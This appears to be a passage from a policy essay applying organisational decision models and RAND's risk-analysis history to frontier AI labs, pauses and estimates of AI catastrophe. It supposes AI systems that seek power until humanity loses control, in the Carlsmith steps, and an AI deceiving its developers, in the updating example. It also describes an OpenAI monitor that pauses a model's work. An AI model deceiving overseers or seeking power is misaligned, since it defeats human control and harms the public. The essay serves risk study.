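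A month later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on disagreement at both companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also argued about keeping the best models for internal use, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People who talk to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues, and both companies said that safety concerns could lead them to slow down. Even so, these are disagreements about the company's basic direction, and a model that gives the company a single set of preferences leaves them out.

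Such disagreements can produce the problem that Arrow found when he asked how a country could have utilities. Imagine a company with three equal groups of staff, who rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Release the model | Keep it internal | Stop training |
| Cautious staff | Keep it internal | Stop training | Release the model |
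| Opponents | Stop training | Release the model | Keep it internal |

The opponents would rather nobody had the model, but if it is going to exist, they don't want one company to have it alone. Two of the three groups prefer release to internal use, two prefer internal use to stopping, and two prefer stopping to release. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each group's preferences are consistent.

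Whoever sets the order of the questions can then choose the answer. If the staff first compare release with internal use, release wins but then loses to stopping. If they first compare release with stopping, stopping wins but then loses to internal use. AI companies don't decide by majority vote, and a chief executive with a firm ranking of the options can settle the choice. But an outsider then has to predict what the chief executive will do and judge how secure that person's position is. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

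Anthropic's delay to its next model is the hardest of these cases to explain with a simple race model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic put off pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He also wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, Anthropic gave up nearly half of a typical lead.

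*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how restraint can benefit an AI company. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but if it is true, companies can influence one another because their staff have views of their own and can leave.

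The three models explain the delay differently and suggest different things to watch for:

| Model | Why Anthropic delayed | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Single rational actor | Better security, alignment and reputation were worth more than six weeks | Anthropic shortens the delay if a rival pulls ahead |
| Routines | The security work was not ready for the planned start | Training starts when the work is finished, whatever rivals do |
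| Bargaining | People who wanted more caution won the argument | The next delay depends on who joins, leaves or gains influence |

Some evidence supports the explanation based on routines. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, so a large security effort was already under way. But a company that valued security highly would have done the same.

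### The case for the simple picture

Leaders sometimes make an organisation act as a single actor. Kennedy overruled his generals, and Amodei announced a costly delay. In both cases, a good guess about what the leader wanted would have predicted the decision better than knowledge of how the organisation was structured.

Competition may also push organisations to act as if they were rational. In 1950 Armen Alchian, who had just played in RAND's first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, published an argument that companies which happen to act profitably survive, while others fail or copy them. Economists can then treat the survivors as if they maximised profit, even if nobody in them calculates well. The argument works best when many companies have competed for many years. Only a handful have built the most advanced AI, and only for a few years, so the weaker ones have had little time to fail. Competition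 also selects for profit, and a company can profit for years from a risk that hasn't yet gone wrong. If Alchian's argument applies to AI, it makes the race models' warning about cutting corners more believable.

The best argument for the single-actor model is that richer models are hard to test. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* found that the 1999 edition of Allison's book had still not resolved some of the conceptual problems. The bargaining model is the most flexible because it includes every player's beliefs, interests and skill, so somebody who already knows the outcome can usually find a coalition to explain it. Allison thought a proper test required interviews with many participants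 while their memories were fresh, and companies in a race are unlikely to allow that.

Allison made one forecast, about when North Vietnam would surrender. On the single-actor model, bombing would make surrender more likely by increasing the harm North Vietnam suffered if it kept fighting. On the model of routines, North Vietnamese officers would underestimate their losses, and early peace offers would conflict with what the army was doing. On the bargaining model, surrender would come only when Hanoi had different leaders or power shifted among them. North Vietnam never surrendered, and it won the war in 1975. Allison was right to doubt that more bombing would bring a quick surrender, but he asked only when North Vietnam would surrender, not whether it would. The bargaining model fits Washington better, because American troops began to leave after Richard Nixon replaced Lyndon Johnson, though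 such a match is easy to find afterwards.

### Sabotage and voluntary pauses

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring a dash for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Their plan depends heavily on governments behaving as single actors. Each government has to notice what its rival is doing, control its own companies and be able to carry out a limited attack. The restrictions of 2026 give the plan some support, since a government that can get a company's models suspended for weeks could probably stop a project it knew about.

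Limited attacks are more doubtful. Kennedy's advisers asked for a strike on a few missile sites and got a plan for 500 sorties. A president who asks for a small cyberattack on a datacentre may get whatever the agencies have rehearsed. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on an order of escalation, but this will help only if their forces can carry out each step separately, which the Tsar's army could not do. Governments that adopt the plan should rehearse the small steps and check that the agencies can stop after each one.

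An attack would also affect arguments inside the rival government, where officials who favoured talks might lose influence to those who wanted a faster and better-protected project. Allison made the same point about bombing, which he thought could make surrender either more or less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues do recognise internal divisions when they discuss spying, since they expect some insiders to leak information or help with sabotage. But if a project's staff don't all obey their own government, a threat against that government may not control them either.

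Voluntary pauses look hopeless if each company is treated as a single player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues think such pauses cannot change the race. Yet OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic delayed its next model four months later. Both pauses were short, and neither shows that a company would hold back for a year while its rivals carried on.

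Divisions inside companies can help rivals cooperate, because employees of different companies may agree with each other more than with their own managers. In a July 2026 open letter, employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that the signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. A race model that treats each company as one player can't represent such an alliance. But divisions can also undermine a pause, since a new chief executive may drop it and a department it doesn't cover may keep working.

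A pause that starts automatically avoids some of these problems. Fortune's September report describes a monitoring system at OpenAI that alerts safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the model's work. The work stops without anyone having to persuade an executive, and stays stopped until someone makes the case for restarting it. Allison's warning about routines still applies, though, because routines work best on problems that somebody expected.

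## Can the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe be put into numbers?

Anyone can put a number on the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, but the number mostly reflects the judgement of the person who chose it. It can still help people find weak safeguards and see what they disagree about. RAND's analysts faced this problem in the 1950s, when they asked how likely an American nuclear weapon was to go off by accident. They could at least study the weapons and the people who handled them, whereas people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have to guess about machines that nobody has built yet.

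### The bomb that had never gone off

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, finished a classified study, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, with help from the statistician Albert Madansky and the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson. No such detonation had ever happened, so counting past cases would have given a probability of zero. The team instead used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. *A History of Bayes’ Theorem* lists this among the rule's notable early successes.

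A clean record proves little. To take invented figures, suppose crews have handled weapons 100,000 times without a detonation. That rules out a chance of one in 10,000 per handling, which would have produced about ten detonations. But it barely helps distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in ten million. At one in a million, crews had a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, and at one in ten million, 99 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two figures equally likely should now assign them probabilities of 48 and 52 per cent.

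If crews handled weapons another million times, a risk of one in a million per handling would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one detonation, while a risk of one in ten million would give about a 10 per cent chance. The Air Force was putting more bombers on alert in 1958, so its past record was a poor guide to its future risk.

Counting couldn't settle the question, so the team had to ask how a detonation might happen. In a recollection quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé said that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that sometimes a single airman had access to a weapon. According to Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), who catalogued the study, Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more sensors to prevent a warhead from firing unless they detected that its use was authorised.

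Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, were working on the same problem. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a safety review of a missile warhead in January 1958. Air Force reviewers wrote that anyone who knew the warhead's circuits could detonate it on purpose with some equipment and a little time, and they proposed relying on guards. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, added switches that would close only when the missile accelerated. An Army officer objected that the switches might stop the weapon from working in a war.

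In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. The National Security Archive (2022), a group that gets secret documents released, reports that the bomb failed to explode because one switch was set to "safe". In October 1961 Sandia recommended that nobody ever be alone with a weapon and that weapons have coded controls. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*).

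It is uncertain how much of this came from Iklé. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* mentions evidence that he first thought of the coded lock but says that he did not push the idea, and Stevens credits the sensing switches to Sandia. The case for the safeguards also did not depend on an exact probability, since a cheap lock was worth fitting whether the chance of a detonation was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 a year.

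Officials needed a number when they had to decide how much safety was enough. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman explains that a 1955 Army study, which Sandia built on two years later, called the risk of accidental nuclear detonations acceptable if they would kill about as many Americans a year, on average, as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. If those disasters kill 200 people a year and one detonation would kill 100,000, this rule allows an average of one detonation every 500 years. Hellman does not endorse the rule, but he applied it to nuclear terrorism for the Federation of American Scientists and found that the risk would have to be at most 0.5 per cent a year.

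In 1968 the Pentagon set a stricter standard: a weapon in an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Engineers couldn't test enough bombs to verify this, so they had to design weapons whose safety they could explain from the physics. For example, they could ensure that a fire would destroy a part the bomb needed to detonate before it destroyed the part that kept it safe. Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that there has still been no accidental nuclear detonation. By Madansky's reasoning, that is encouraging but doesn't prove that the weapons meet the standard.

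### Ellsberg's urn

In 1950 an economist asked the statistician David Blackwell, a RAND consultant, for the probability of another world war within five years. Blackwell replied that the question made no sense, because probability applies to events that happen over and over. The economist had to write a report and had already heard the same unhelpful answer from several other statisticians. Luke Muehlhauser retells the story in a summary of Sharon McGrayne's history of Bayes' rule.

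In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage offered a way to assign a probability to an unprecedented event. In his approach, a person's probability for a war is the odds at which they would bet on it. He showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had such a probability for every event. This result extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to cases where the probabilities are not given.

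In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, used a thought experiment to challenge the idea that every uncertainty can be expressed as a probability. You draw one ball from an urn of 90. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
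| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single probability for black can explain both choices. Someone who prefers A to B must think black is less likely than red. But C and D both pay on yellow, so someone who prefers D to C must think black is more likely than red. Ellsberg found that many people, including some who knew the axioms well, kept their choices after he explained the conflict.

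He thought they were being sensible, and suggested a rule that fits their choices. The rule gives some weight to the average payoff on your best guess and some to the worst average payoff that the evidence allows. With equal weights and a best guess of 30 black balls, A is worth $33 and B only $17, while D is worth $67 and C $50. People who choose this way treat a known probability of one-third differently from a guessed one.

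The economist Howard Raiffa replied that if you can choose your colour, you can toss a coin to decide between black and yellow. Your chance of winning is then exactly one-third, whatever is in the urn, so the unknown mixture should not bother you. This works for urns but doesn't help with AI, because nobody can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on advanced AI being dangerous or safe.

However, Ellsberg's rule does not automatically favour caution about AI. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, the rule gives extra weight to the higher estimate, which is a reason to slow down. But slowing down also has uncertain effects, since a less careful rival might take the lead. Someone who dislikes unknown odds still has to judge whether slowing down or continuing has the worse odds.

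### RAND's critics of RAND

Edward Quade spent much of his career warning other analysts about their methods. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (1966), he counted uncertainty and what he called "nonquantifiables" among the difficulties that any analyst would face, because they are part of the problem itself. He still thought analysis offered a decision-maker more than older methods did.

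Ralph Strauch, a RAND mathematician, was harsher in the mid-1970s. His *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool* divided problems by how well mathematics fits them. The path of a shell obeys known laws, so anyone can check a calculation of it without trusting the person who did it. Many policy problems are "squishy", meaning that they may look well defined once an analyst has written equations for them, but not when someone examines them closely.

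Strauch pointed out that an analyst uses judgement twice, first to turn a messy problem into a mathematical one, and then to turn the mathematical answer into advice. The mathematics covers only the step in between, so even perfect calculations do not make the advice objective. He said that expecting a method to guarantee valid results was like expecting a brand of paintbrush to guarantee fine paintings.

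Strauch's remedy was to change how people use models. An analyst can treat a model as a surrogate, which stands in for the problem, or as a perspective, which is more like a drawing of a solid object. A drawing leaves out a dimension but helps someone who already knows the object think about it. Strauch thought most models of squishy problems should be used as perspectives. He thanked Quade and Herbert Goldhamer for comments, and his argument resembles the one Goldhamer's social scientists had made against the mathematicians' Cold War Game twenty years earlier.

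By 1980 Quade was working with Giandomenico Majone, an Italian statistician, at an international institute for systems analysis in Austria. In *Beware the Pitfalls*, Majone and Quade (1980) complain that people treat numerical results as facts rather than evidence, and forget how much the results would change with different data or a different model. Governments may act when growth falls by a percentage point or two, although national income figures are accurate only to within 10 to 15 per cent. Majone and Quade also found the criterion problem in a study of the Delaware River. Economists accepted the engineers' measure of water quality, dissolved oxygen, and compared plans that would not have improved the river for recreation.

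*Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (Davis, 2010) explains why analysts shouldn't leave out a factor just because they can't measure it. If loyalty or leadership affects a battle and the model omits it, the analyst has guessed that its effect is zero. Paul Davis, who worked at RAND, thought a rough estimate was better, and said that such factors could easily double or halve a result.

### How to build a probability of AI catastrophe

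Surveys ask experts directly for the chance of an AI catastrophe. The other common method is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is a 2021 report on the period up to 2070 by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks: 65 per cent.
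2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some of these systems seek power and do serious damage: 65 per cent.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40 per cent.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

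Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5.1 per cent. Because errors multiply too, the result is sensitive to changes in the individual probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises it to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to less than 2 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this method tends to make events look too unlikely. People who split a prediction into many steps rarely give any step a very high probability, even when the earlier steps make it nearly certain, and they forget other routes to the same result. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 multiplied the probabilities of clearing six hurdles and gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Someone who treats each step as nearly certain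 can make the opposite mistake, reaching a high overall probability without noticing how many guesses it contains.

People use the total in an expected-value argument. Suppose a government could delay the most advanced AI by a year. Suppose also that the delay would do 1 unit of harm through lost benefits, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and the delay would prevent a fifth of catastrophes.

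- With Carlsmith's figures, the delay is worth 0.2 × 0.0514 × 100 = 1.03, slightly more than it costs. The government should delay.
- If step 3 is 38 per cent instead of 40, the total falls to 4.9 per cent and the delay is worth 0.98. The government should go ahead.

As in the earlier choice between two radars, the answer depends on two percentage points that nobody can measure. By this calculation, the decision is close, and the government should look harder at how much a delay would help, though that figure is also a guess.

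Some people avoid such close calls by assigning an enormous loss to the catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) cite an estimate by Jason Matheny, made long before he ran RAND, that at least 10^16 people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, and an expected-value maximiser should prefer it to a programme certain to save 9,000 people today. But nobody could tell whether a policy had cut the risk by one in a trillion or raised it by the same amount. The argument shows how a large enough loss can make the probability almost irrelevant, though most people who worry about AI don't need it because they think the risk is at least a few per cent.

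### In defence of rough numbers

Vague words have problems too, because people can agree on them while meaning different odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

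Even a very rough figure may be enough for some decisions. If the chance of nuclear war were one in 100 million a year, most people could safely ignore it. At 1 per cent a year, as Hellman points out, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience one. The chance over 85 years would be about 57 per cent. Showing only that the risk was nearer to 1 per cent than to one in 100 million would therefore settle an important argument.

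Insurers have sometimes estimated unprecedented risks quite well. In the 1950s an insurance executive wanted to know the chance that two airliners would collide in mid-air, which had never happened. Counting past cases again gave zero. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, the insurer's chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, used data on other airline accidents instead and warned of anything from zero to four collisions in the next ten years. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and another two collided over New York in 1960. His range was wide but useful to a company setting its premiums. He also had many related accidents to study, which forecasters of an AI catastrophe do not have.

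An explicit number also lets people dispute its parts and revise it. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that Carlsmith's 65 per cent for step 1 now looks too low. Raising it to 95 per cent and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a total of 7.5 per cent. A critic who thinks step 5 is absurd can work out how much that objection changes the total, which would be impossible if Carlsmith had said only that he was worried.

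Savage thought that people who start with different probabilities will come to agree as evidence accumulates. This may take a lot of evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and a pessimist puts it at 20. Both then see an AI system deceive its developers, and both consider this twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. If they update correctly, the sceptic moves to about 2 per cent and the pessimist to about 33, so they are still far apart.

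### Choosing a plan without agreeing on the odds

Davis blames much bad defence planning on "best estimates". American planners in the 1980s studied a Soviet attack on the Persian Gulf so closely that they were unprepared for one by Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990. Their organisations had chosen one standard scenario, and analysts worked out what to buy for it. Davis wanted plans that let forces take on unexpected missions, cope with unexpected circumstances and recover from shocks.

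RAND's best-developed method for this is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They designed it for deep uncertainty, a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. Water planners in the American West have used it to prepare for a changing climate. It has five steps:

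1. The analysts and the people affected list their goals, the actions they could take, the uncertainties, and one or more models that connect them.
2. A computer tests each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that make a promising plan fail.
4. They compare the plans, often by regret, meaning how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.
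5. They improve the plans, usually by adding signs to watch for and actions to take if those signs appear, and test them again.

The table applies this to AI, using three futures and invented values. A staged plan releases more capable systems one at a time and stops if tests show a problem.

| Plan | Alignment is easy | It is hard, and tests reveal this | It is hard, and tests miss it | Largest regret |
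|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −100 | −100 | 150 |
| Long pause | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Staged | 85 | 50 | −80 | 100 |
| Staged, but stops when tests are inconclusive | 70 | 45 | 10 | 30 |

The staged plan fails badly when tests miss the danger, so the analysts know what to fix. The last row shows the repaired plan, which gives up some benefits but never has a terrible result.

The final comparison still depends on a probability, but a rough estimate is enough. Full speed is better than the repaired plan only if the chance that alignment is easy is above about 80 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 70 can therefore support the same plan, and they need to argue only with people whose estimates are above the threshold.

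The method still depends on judgement. Somebody has to choose the values in the table, and the table leaves out any future that nobody thought of. One far-fetched future can also determine a plan's largest regret, so a person who wants to block the plan has a reason to invent one. But a plan that does tolerably in many futures is less likely to fail just because one guess was two percentage points too high.

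### Who decides?

An analyst has to decide what counts as an existential catastrophe before calculating the chance of one. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's usual answer comes from an unusual set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". These values are the transhumanism and maximising of well-being that Bostrom's institute started with, together with the view that effects on the far future often matter most. They say that a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, although many people would call it a success.

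The definition of catastrophe affects the advice, because anyone who counts permanent stagnation, and not only deaths, has to treat a very long pause in AI development as dangerous in itself.

Cremer and Kemp think it is risky to rely on one small group's moral view when so much is uncertain, especially as the group advises governments and gets much of its money from very rich donors. They do not claim that a moral view must be false because it is unpopular. But a mistaken response could itself do great harm. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which futures are good, to state their assumptions, and to let a wider public weigh the policies. In 1980, Majone and Quade's book *Pitfalls of Analysis* noted a similar danger, that analysts tend to recommend moving decisions to senior staff at the centre.

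Secrecy makes it harder for the public to take part. In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* that there were "no experts on Accidental War", only people with more or less vivid imaginations who read newspapers and RAND reports. This was unfair to Iklé, but they could not have known that because his study of the subject was classified.

It also hampered the experts. When Carl Carlson of Sandia reviewed past weapon accidents in the late 1950s, he found little data, and his engineers had no proper way to learn about new ones. In 1974 Sandia warned that seven kinds of air-delivered weapon needed safety changes or retirement, but officials mostly stalled. In the late 1980s senior officials were still avoiding questions about one missile warhead. The defence secretary banned it from bombers on peacetime alert in 1990, after Congress took an interest and the *Washington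 Post* exposed the problem. Stevens wrote this history so that other specialists could learn from it, but it reached the public only in 2022, eight years after the National Security Archive asked for it.

Some secrecy was justified. Stevens himself recommended restricting the manuals because he worried that soldiers could learn enough from them to set off a weapon without permission. AI companies have similar reasons to protect their models' weights and the details of dangerous abilities. But they also decide what outsiders learn about their accidents, and the dispute over what OpenAI's staff could tell METR shows how easily security secrets get mixed up with information about accidents.

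Defenders of the field have a good reply to part of the democratic objection. In a 2023 paper, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they count only their own living citizens and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Cutting the chance that everyone in the United States dies by 0.1 percentage points would save about 330,000 lives on average. American agencies value a life at around $10 million in judging safety rules, so the cut would be worth about $3.3 trillion. Voters can accept this argument without having an opinion about the far future. Shulman and Thornley also thought that a democratic government should not make its citizens pay much more than such an analysis supports.

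Somebody still has to estimate the 0.1 percentage points, and a public vote can't show whether a safeguard works. Citizens are better placed to judge the other inputs, such as how much they would lose from a year's delay and how much risk they would accept to avoid it. In the delay example above, those judgements affect the answer as much as anything an AI researcher knows.
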